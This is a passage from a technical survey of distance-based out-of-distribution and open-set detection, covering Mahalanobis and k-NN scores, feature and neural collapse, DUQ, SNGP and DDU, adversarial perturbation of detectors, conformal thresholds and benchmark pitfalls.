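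*One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) combined PEELER with several standard open-set techniques and found that techniques that work with large training sets do not always work with few examples. It proposes learning a separate feature space for each class, used only to decide whether a query belongs to that class. This method needs no unknown classes in training, and adding it to PEELER improved rejection without lowering accuracy on the known classes.

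### Open-set work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent designs add a separate way to reject queries to the prototypes. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) compares them on videos of human actions. One design has an extra "garbage" prototype and rejects a query if this prototype gets the highest probability. Another trains a small separate network to decide whether to accept the query. The benchmark reports AUROC alongside a measure that counts a known query as correct only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. A detector that rejects all unknown classes but confuses the known ones with each other would still get a perfect AUROC. *ProtoConNet* (2025) works with four images per class. It combines existing images to generate more training samples and trains a mapping that aligns image features with their class prototypes.

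Relative closeness is sometimes a better signal than absolute closeness. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) traces artificial speech to the program that generated it and rejects speech from unknown programs. The margin between the best match and the other matching classes worked better than raw similarity to the best match, because unknown programs tended to match several known classes weakly, like the fox that lies between cats and dogs. A margin suits such inputs for the same reason as the centroid ratio does, whereas Jeong and colleagues' unknown classes evidently also differed in absolute distance. In the speech experiment, using more prototypes separated the known programs better but covered more of the feature space, so an unknown program was more likely to land near a prototype.

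*Open Horizons* (2025) tests detection of unknown classes on three networks with fixed weights and finds that the features matter more than the choice of score. Few-shot systems often rely on fixed networks of this kind, although these tests are not few-shot.

| AUROC, in % | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.05 | 65.73 | 84.47 |
| Energy | 64.64 | 70.64 | 87.46 |
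| Mahalanobis distance | 48.10 | 49.06 | 87.68 |
| k-NN distance | 52.61 | 50.90 | 87.95 |

Both distances performed close to chance on the first two networks but had the highest AUROCs on CLIP's features, where they beat energy by less than a point. In satellite and aerial images, *RSAJEV* (2026) found that prototype and Mahalanobis scores were the best of five at recognising unknown classes. This held when seven of the 21 land-use classes were left out of training.

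### Adding a class by its mean

The detector of Lee and colleagues can take in a new class without retraining the network. It computes the mean of the new class's feature vectors and their covariance matrix S_new around that mean. It then updates the covariance matrix S shared by the C existing classes:

S ← (C·S + S_new) / (C + 1).

Lee and colleagues report that this classifier beat both Euclidean distance to the class means and a retrained softmax classifier.

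The update gives every class the same weight, however few examples it has. If a new class has only one example, that example is the class mean, so S_new is zero. With ten existing classes, adding such a class multiplies S by 10/11 and raises every squared Mahalanobis distance by 10%. In the 512-feature model, the average squared distance for the old classes rises from 512 to 563, and the old threshold of 566 flags nearly half of their members instead of 5%. It is safer to leave S unchanged until the new class has enough examples to estimate its spread.

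The nearest-mean rule can also assign queries from a new class to a class with many more examples. Suppose the new class has one example and its true mean is a distance of 10 from that of a well-sampled class. In the 512-feature model, a query from the new class has an expected squared distance of 1,024 from its own prototype but only 512 + 100 = 612 from the other class's, so the rule almost always picks the wrong class. Dividing each squared distance by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the class, gives 512 and 612, which restores the right order on average. The problem disappears if the features vary in only ten directions, because the expected squared distances are then 20 and 110. Standard few-shot tests avoid the problem by giving every class the same number of examples.

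### From flagged inputs to a new class

*Online Open World Recognition* (2016) points out that a nearest-class-mean classifier does not recognise when an input belongs to a new class. It needs a rejection rule to detect this. The first example of the new class can then serve as its initial mean, and later examples can refine it. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) notes that most open-set methods only label an input "unknown", while an assistant that learns a user's personal concepts also has to give each new concept its own identity. *Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) extends few-shot open-set recognition from rejecting inputs to sorting them into specific new categories.

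Flagged inputs should become a class only if they belong together. They may include a new species, blurred photographs of known animals and a few house numbers, which have in common only that they are far from the known centroids. As with a ring-shaped class, the mean of such a mixed group may lie where there are no data. One can check whether the members lie about as close to their own mean as members of known classes do to theirs. Even a compact group may consist of cats photographed through a dirty lens, so a person still has to decide whether it should get its own label.

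The mean should also include members of the class that the detector missed. Suppose a new class has a single feature with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the detector flags only values above 3. The flagged half has a mean of 3.8, so a centroid computed from it alone lies too far from the known classes. Once someone has identified the class, collecting new examples regardless of their detector scores removes this bias.

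Finally, the features have to separate the new class from the old ones. If two classes overlap heavily in feature space, as cats and dogs did in the test by Li and colleagues, their means may nearly coincide, and adding the new class mostly creates confusion between them. More examples make the mean more precise but do not move the classes apart. The network then needs retraining, which is how Jorgensen and colleagues turned Zoom traffic from an unfamiliar input into a known class.

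## How the network's features distort distance

A distance between feature vectors is informative only if the network preserves enough of the differences between its inputs. A network can merge an unfamiliar input with the training data, and it can also move two nearly identical inputs far apart. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, exclude both failures with a two-sided bound:

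L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

Here the feature map h maps an input to its feature vector. For any two inputs x and x′, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, and ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ is the distance between their feature vectors. The constants L₁ and L₂ are positive, with L₁ below 1 and L₂ above 1. If L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 3, two inputs 10 apart must have feature vectors between 5 and 30 apart. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same feature vector, and the upper bound limits how much a small change in the input can change the feature vector.

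The usefulness of this condition depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues intend a distance that reflects meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in meaning. Researchers have no agreed formula for such a distance between photographs, so they constrain the network relative to distances between pixel values, which are a poor guide to content. The lower bound also cannot hold for every pair of possible images if the feature vector is shorter than the image, because no continuous function can map, for example, all images of 3,072 values to different vectors of length 512. The bound could still hold for realistic images, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible images.

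### Feature collapse

Suppose a network learns to separate red squares from blue squares. Colour alone determines the label, so the network may reduce each image to a single feature, 1 for red and 0 for blue. A red triangle then has the feature 1, like the red squares in the training set. Its k-NN distance and its distance to the nearest centroid are both 0, although the training set contains no triangles. Because the triangle and the red squares are different inputs with the same feature, no positive L₁ satisfies the bound.

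van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this merging feature collapse. They point out that training data cannot settle which differences a network should ignore. In their example, each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and only the sign of x₁ affects the label. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like any other. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning about such a value. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. Forcing a network to keep all such differences can also make classification harder.

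In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) observed collapse in networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous. They used pictures of clothing as OOD data and estimated the density of the feature vectors. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 trained with a constraint that encourages the two-sided bound. The networks differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison does not show which prevented the overlap.

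### Neural collapse

Late in training, each class's feature vectors contract towards their centroid. This contraction, called neural collapse, also reduces the number of directions in which the features vary. In the ideal form that Papyan and colleagues described, all the feature vectors in a class equal its centroid. The centroids of C classes vary in at most C − 1 directions, so the training features do not vary in any other direction.

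Neural collapse describes the features of training examples and does not determine where OOD inputs fall in feature space. Mahalanobis distance easily detects an OOD input that deviates clearly in directions in which the training data hardly vary. But if training has also suppressed the network's response to OOD inputs in those directions, the input may deviate no more than the training data do, and its distance will be in the normal range. Neural collapse can therefore help or harm detection, depending on whether OOD inputs still deviate in those directions.

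Researchers disagree about which effect dominates. *MahaVar* uses neural collapse to explain why its score works, whereas Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call the same geometry catastrophic for OOD detection. Recent papers also give conflicting accounts of a study by Haas and colleagues (2022). Yang and colleagues write that it found features close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, writes that Haas and colleagues improved detection by scaling feature vectors to length 1, which caused neural collapse earlier in training. The study's title, which links neural collapse to "improved out-of-distribution detection", fits Ray's description better.

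### Training on a single domain

Yang and colleagues study networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Every class shares the general look of a slide, so it does not help predict the label. The usual classification loss does not reward the network for representing this look, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to remove it. A satellite photograph may then differ from the slides mainly in directions that training has suppressed.

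Yang and colleagues measured how many directions the features vary in by computing their effective rank, which equals r if the variance is spread evenly over r directions. The features of a ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue had an effective rank of only 5.2, although each feature vector has 2,048 coordinates. The effective rank was close to the number of classes in six of eight datasets, but it was about 62 times that number for photographs of rocks, which vary a lot within each class.

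Their theorem states when k-NN distance fails on such features. Split each feature vector into a part along the main directions, which separate the classes, and a remainder. Let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the remainder, and let ε measure how differently in-distribution and OOD inputs are distributed along the main directions. Then

W₁ ≤ L · ε + 4 · L · τ².

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the k-NN scores of the two groups, which is the smallest average shift needed to make one group's scores match the other's. The constant L is at most 1. If the remainders are short, ignoring them hardly changes any distance. If the two groups are also similar along the main directions, their distances to the training data must be similar.

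Mahalanobis distance can fail for the same reason, even though it magnifies deviations in directions with little variance. Adding a constant C to the diagonal of the covariance matrix limits this magnification, so what remains of the difference adds at most its squared length divided by C to the squared distance. Softmax confidence and the energy score also fail if the output layer gives little weight to what remains. Combining these scores would not help, because they all use features that no longer contain the difference.

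The theorem depends on the strong assumption that the remainders of OOD inputs are as short as those of in-distribution inputs. Yang and colleagues measured longer average remainders for OOD images in 38 of 40 training splits, so some of the signal survived. The limit on Mahalanobis distance is also loose when C is small. If the squared length of the remainder is 0.01, its contribution is at most 0.01 when C = 1 but can reach 1,000 when C = 0.00001.

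The inequality is also weaker evidence of failure than it appears. Its proof supports only a term proportional to τ, which is much larger than the stated 4τ² when τ is small. More importantly, scores that are close together can still separate in-distribution from OOD inputs. If every in-distribution input scores 0.001 and every OOD input scores 0.002, W₁ is only 0.001, but the AUROC is 100%.

In their tests, the failure was partial. With each method's threshold set to catch 95% of images from other domains, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 25.55% of in-distribution images, compared with 34.98% for k-NN distance, 44.77% for a recent detector designed around neural collapse and 51.31% for softmax confidence. New classes from the same domain were much harder to detect, and at the same 95% detection rate both distance scores wrongly flagged about 70% of in-distribution images.

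### Pulling features towards their centres

CenterLoss is a training penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. It should make the classes more compact, which sounds helpful for a centroid score. Ray tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found slightly better detection without the penalty:

| AUROC, in % | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
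|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 91.63 | 93.72 |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 89.55 | 90.79 |
| Random noise | 99.80 | 100.00 |
| Average | 93.66 | 94.83 |

Classification accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss, at 93.40% compared with 93.11%. Ray suggests that very tight classes leave less room to separate OOD inputs that fall between them, or that they make the covariance matrix unreliable.

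The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged 93.37% AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%, so the 1.17-point difference in the table could be partly chance. The tested score also combined distance with other measures. A small network, trained on house numbers and noise as examples of OOD inputs, computed the score from the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the centroids and the entropy of the class probabilities.

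Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with contrastive training, which also pulls images of the same class together. On their single-domain datasets, it raised the share of in-distribution images that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged from 25.55% to 32.02% when the out-of-distribution images came from other domains, and from 70.12% to 80.76% when they came from new classes. But it helped k-NN distance with new classes, and Sun and colleagues had found large gains from contrastive training on more varied datasets. Whether compact classes hurt detection evidently depends on the data and on what the training does to features that the classes share.

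### DUQ: learned centroids and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent feature collapse during training. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), replaces the softmax with a radial kernel, a function that decreases with distance from a centroid. For class c, the kernel value is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c · f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix and e_c is the centroid, a vector of length n. The length scale σ controls how fast the value falls. *probly* (2026), a software package that implements DUQ, uses σ = 0.1. An average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate then gives a kernel value of 0.61, one of 0.04 gives 0.14, and one of 0.09 gives 0.01.

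The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and the prediction is uncertain if that value is low. All the values can be low at once because, unlike softmax probabilities, they don't have to add up to 1. During training, the loss pushes the value for the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. Each centroid is a running average of its class's transformed feature vectors, updated slowly to keep training stable.

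None of this determines where OOD inputs go, so van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the sum of the kernel values responds to small changes in the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows as the gradient gets shorter or longer. In a test with two-dimensional data, penalizing only gradients longer than 1 gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates. This makes sense because a network that maps every input to the same point has a gradient of zero and would avoid that penalty.

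The two-sided penalty still does not guarantee the lower bound. A function that returns the colour value of an image has a gradient of length 1, which meets the target, but it ignores shape. This can happen because the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their explanation of why the penalty encourages sensitivity speculative.

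DUQ is also hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50 did not produce a model of reasonable quality. The researchers suspected that the gradient penalty was the cause and replaced it with spectral normalisation, the constraint that SNGP uses. With careful tuning, this version reached an AUROC of 88.7% on house numbers, but with a spread of 6.3 points. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) proposes another replacement, a network whose structure enforces the two-sided bound without a penalty.

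### SNGP: spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), the method of Liu and colleagues, starts from a property of residual networks. Each block in such a network computes x + g(x), so it keeps its input and adds a correction. Suppose that changing the input by a distance d changes the correction by at most αd, where α is less than 1. The correction can then shorten or lengthen the distance between two inputs by at most αd, so their new distance lies between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d. After B blocks, the constants in the two-sided bound are

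L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this factor exceeds a chosen limit. A limit below 1 gives the bound above, provided the rest of the block does not stretch distances.

The guarantee becomes weak in deep networks. With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 28% of their original size or grow 3.1-fold. With α = 0.5, they can shrink to 0.02% or grow 130-fold, so the lower bound hardly rules out collapse. Researchers also often choose limits too high for the proof to hold. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses a limit of 3. Liu and colleagues explain that other parts of a network, such as batch normalisation, rescale its sensitivity,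 so the limit needs adjusting in practice.

The output layer of SNGP is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives each logit a mean and a variance. The variance is low near the training feature vectors and approaches a fixed maximum far from them. With a single noise-free training point and the kernel exp(−distance²/2), the variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. High variance makes the class probabilities more equal. An exact Gaussian process must compare all pairs of training examples, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with 1,024 random features.

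They tested each component separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
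| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither component helped alone, but together they raised the score by 0.04 to 0.06. This supports the idea that a distance-based output layer needs features that preserve distance. But spectral normalisation also changes training in other ways, so the gain may have another cause. Liu and colleagues also chose their formula for the OOD score because it works better for distance-aware models, which may favour SNGP.

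SNGP also did well on text. A language model trained to sort chatbot requests into 150 services had to detect requests that fit none of them. The AUROC was 96.9% with SNGP, 96.4% with the ensemble and 89.7% with the ordinary network. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) keeps the constraint on the features but approximates the Gaussian process with a limited set of reference points, and reports further gains in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

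### DDU: Gaussian densities on constrained features

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and scores an input by

q(z) = Σ π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c).

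Here z is the feature vector, π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is a Gaussian density with the class's mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c. A low density signals an unfamiliar input, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities separately indicates ambiguity. DUQ cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, because an input between two centroids may have a low kernel value for both, as does an input far from every centroid.

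The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| AUROC, in % | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |

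DDU did about as well as an ensemble with roughly a fifth of the computation. DUQ did worse than softmax entropy on all three collections, and SNGP did slightly worse on house numbers. The results suggest that a simple density is enough, but they do not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. Pearce and colleagues also beat softmax confidence with a density on features from an ordinary network, so some of DDU's advantage may not come from spectral normalisation.

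### Prototype layers without the bound

Zhang and colleagues dropped the constraint. Their method, DDAR, learns prototypes during training instead of using class means. It computes the cosine similarity between the feature vector and each of 64 or 256 prototypes, exponentiates the results, and passes them to a radial kernel like DUQ's. Two additional losses are meant to keep the prototypes distinct and to prevent the network from relying on only one.

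They compared the methods on a 12-layer network, with SVHN as the OOD data:

| AUROC, in % | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 92.8 | 76.3 |
| DUQ | 93.9 | 77.7 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 82.1 |
| DDU | 93.6 | 82.6 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 94.9 | 82.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 94.7 | 83.2 |

DDAR matched the constrained methods, so results at this level don't require the constraint. On CIFAR-100, its lead over DDU is smaller than either method's standard deviation. DDU's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was more than four points lower than in the test by Mukhoti and colleagues, which used a different network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a general warning by Postels and colleagues (2022) that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices.

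Zhang and colleagues also argue that the constraint can make collapse worse. They cite a theorem that a function's outputs on Gaussian inputs concentrate more tightly around their mean as L₂ gets smaller. This does not show that detection suffers. Halving every feature halves L₂ and brings all outputs closer together, but it leaves the order of the distances, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The theorem also leaves out the lower bound, which is meant to prevent collapse. For DDAR itself, Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound, which even a network that maps every input to the same point would satisfy.

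### Earlier layers and pretrained networks

An alternative to changing the training is to use features from earlier layers, before the last layers discard information. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers for this purpose. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* fits DDU's Gaussian densities to the activations of an intermediate layer, first projecting them to fewer dimensions because there can be many of them.

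Ray combined 128 features from an early stage of the network, which mainly reflect texture, with 512 from the last stage. With CenterLoss, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 89.88% to 91.63% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 classes (89.67% against 89.55%). The result fits the idea that earlier layers help with images that look different on the surface, but each version was run only once.

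Networks pretrained on large and varied image collections can also preserve features that they would not learn from a narrow dataset. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2 both with its weights fixed and after fine-tuning (further training) on each single-domain dataset. They also used its features to guide a ResNet-50's training. For each training image, they removed from DINOv2's feature vector the directions that separate the classes, then trained the ResNet-50 to predict the rest while learning to classify. The trained ResNet-50 works without DINOv2.

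The table gives the share of in-distribution images that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of OOD images.

| Network | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| DINOv2, fixed weights | 1.09% | 81.21% |

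With fixed weights, DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly but was the worst of the four at detecting new classes. Its features distinguish a tissue slide from a satellite photograph, but they do not separate tissue types well enough to reveal one that was missing from the training set. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but lost most of the advantage on other domains. The effective rank of the features fell during fine-tuning, so training can discard useful directions even when the initial features are rich. Guided training improved both results, but it still wrongly flagged well over half of the in-distribution images to catch new classes.

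Pretraining can help much more with new classes if the pretraining data cover them. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with thousands of classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 97.98%, above an estimated human score of about 96%. ImageNet-21k contains many kinds of animals and vehicles, so the network had probably already learned features for the CIFAR-10 classes, even though they were not among the labels used in fine-tuning.

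### Oversensitivity to small changes

Even when a detector performs well on ordinary OOD images, the network's features can be oversensitive, changing greatly in response to a tiny change in the input. Fort altered CIFAR-10 images so that the detector would score them as in-distribution, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. This is one brightness level in a standard image file, a change people would hardly notice.

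| AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, in % | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP, with class names | 94.68 | below 10 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the altered OOD images usually looked more familiar than real in-distribution images. A similarly small change can also make an in-distribution image look unfamiliar. One such change raised the squared Mahalanobis distance of a photograph of a crab, a CIFAR-100 class, from about 1,000, which is typical of in-distribution images, to about 2,800, which is typical of CIFAR-10 images.

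Detection also deteriorated on far-OOD images. For SVHN house numbers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, and that of relative Mahalanobis distance fell from 97.19% to 43.22%. The relative score lost most of the large advantage it had on CIFAR-10.

Averaging the scores of two different networks improved detection on altered images. With Mahalanobis distance, the networks' AUROCs on these images were 56.14% and 54.94% separately and 68.67% combined. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the combination reached 78.64%, still 19 points below its AUROC on unaltered images.

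Image resolution had an even larger effect. The network receives images of 384 by 384 pixels, but the CIFAR originals are 32 by 32. When Fort restricted the changes to the small originals, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell only to 93.11%. The enlarged images have 144 times as many values for an attacker to change. The restriction therefore protects a system only if its inputs are small images and nobody can alter them after enlargement.

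Fort used a simple attack on at most 128 images per test, so a stronger attack could lower these figures further. Another defence is to train on altered images. Ray describes ALOE (Chen and colleagues, 2020), which does this with both in-distribution and OOD examples.

Fort's networks had no explicit two-sided bound, so the results do not show whether one would help. An upper bound limits how far a small input change can move the feature vector, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. With α = 0.5 and 12 residual blocks, an input change of length 0.1 could still move the feature vector by 13.

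## Thresholds, benchmark results and prediction errors

A distance score only ranks inputs by how unusual they look. To act on it, someone has to set a threshold for raising an alarm, which determines how many alarms are false.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold is usually a quantile of the scores of held-out in-distribution inputs. For example, setting it at the 50th largest of 1,000 scores flags about 5% of new in-distribution inputs.

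A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1. If the held-out inputs, called the calibration set, have scores s₁, …, s_n, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 9. An input with a score of 6 has a p-value of (1 + 2)/(1 + 9) = 0.3, because two of the nine calibration scores are at least as high. An input with a score of 12 has a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with nine calibration examples. A rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples. The credibility in Deep k-NN is almost the same quantity, but without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator.

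If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, a new in-distribution score has the same chance of taking any rank, so the probability that its p-value is α or less is at most α. This guarantee holds for any network, distance and number of features, but it is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 1,000 examples, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100 examples by about 2.

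The guarantee only covers false alarms. If the score were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but the detector would catch only 5% of OOD inputs.

Exchangeability fails if the calibration set consists of training images or if conditions change after calibration. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) do not claim the conformal guarantee in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, which tests a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites, because lighting, operators and hardware can all change. For each of several scores, including Mahalanobis distance, they calibrated one threshold on 45 videos of successful readings and another on 37 videos of known failures. A video whose score exceeds both thresholds counts as OOD. They used only the highest score in each video because consecutive frames resemble each other. They report over 90% accuracy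 in separating successes, known failures and OOD videos.

A threshold is also harder to choose by hand when the scores are bunched together. When Berger and colleagues applied ODIN's input perturbation to chest X-rays, nearly all the confidences moved close to 100%. Only a higher softmax temperature spread them out enough to make a cut-off easy to choose, although the AUROC was the same at every temperature they tried. A threshold set at a quantile avoids most of this difficulty because it depends only on the order of the scores.

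### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of normal inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 9,900 are normal. The detector raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 90/585, or about 15%, of its alarms are real. In general, the share is

π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f),

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, t is the share of OOD inputs caught and f is the share of normal inputs flagged.

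| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

This detector would look excellent on a benchmark, with an AUROC of 98% if its scores for normal and OOD inputs followed Gaussian distributions with the same variance. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.5% of normal inputs would make 56% of its alarms real when 1% of inputs are OOD, but it would then catch only 64% of OOD inputs.

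A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that an input has a 95% chance of being OOD. Calculating that probability requires an estimate of how common OOD inputs are, which a calibration set of normal inputs cannot provide.

### Results on shared benchmarks

On the OpenOOD collections for ImageNet, whether distance beats softmax confidence depends on how much the OOD images differ from the training images. *RankOOD* reported that k-NN distance missed fewer far-OOD images than softmax confidence but more near-OOD ones. In Müller and Hein's test on SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection, Mahalanobis distance missed more images than the energy score, even after normalisation.

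Changing the dataset can reverse the ranking of methods. Berger and colleagues compared several methods on a standard test, CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers, and on two chest X-ray tests. In the first X-ray test, the network learned to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the OOD images showed fractures. In the second, it learned to distinguish lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and the OOD images showed fractures or pneumonia.

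| AUROC, in % | House numbers | First X-ray test | Second X-ray test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best single-network method on house numbers but worse than softmax confidence in the first X-ray test. The researchers suspected that the layer they used for X-rays, with about 400,000 activations, was too large for the method. Reducing its size made the results slightly worse, so they rejected that explanation. Plots of the features showed that the fractures overlapped with the known conditions, whereas the house numbers had formed a separate group. The X-ray network also had a different depth and width, so the change of dataset may not fully explain the reversal.

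Architecture affects benchmark results even when the images stay the same. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) compared several scores on ImageNet classifiers. The OOD images came from ImageNet-V2, which imitates the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The Mahalanobis score used one Gaussian for all classes. The nearest-neighbour score used DINOv2 features instead of the classifier's own.

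| AUROC, in % | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, softmax confidence | 62.3 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-101, energy | 59.2 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-101, Mahalanobis distance | 56.8 | 89.5 |
| DeiT-Tiny, ODIN | 58.8 | 88.8 |
| DeiT-Tiny, energy | 58.6 | 79.8 |
| DeiT-Tiny, Mahalanobis distance | 58.5 | 72.4 |
| DINOv2, nearest-neighbour distance | 58.7 | 85.1 |

On ObjectNet, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than softmax confidence with the ResNet, a convolutional network, and 16 points worse than ODIN with DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer. The first row is also an ODIN result, but tuning had switched off both the perturbation and the temperature scaling, leaving plain softmax confidence.

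Pretraining also affects the ranking, because it determines which differences between images the features capture. For example, Fort's high score on CIFAR-10 images came from a network pretrained on similar animals and vehicles, so it does not show how the network would handle a class that is entirely new to it.

### Contaminated test sets and tuning on OOD data

An OOD test set is contaminated if some of its images belong to classes the network was trained on, and this can change which detector scores best. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95% on truly new classes but only 50% on the contaminating images, because it cannot tell them from in-distribution ones. If they make up 30% of the test set, the measured AUROC is 0.7 · 95 + 0.3 · 50 = 81.5%. Another detector that responds to image compression rather than class may score 85% on all the OOD images if they are all compressed unusually.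 It would then rank above the first detector, although it is worse at detecting new classes.

The ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet tests are an extreme case, because every image in them has a correct ImageNet label. The images count as OOD because they come from a different source, but a detector that flags them all also rejects many correct predictions. The AUROCs near 60% on ImageNet-V2 are arguably desirable.

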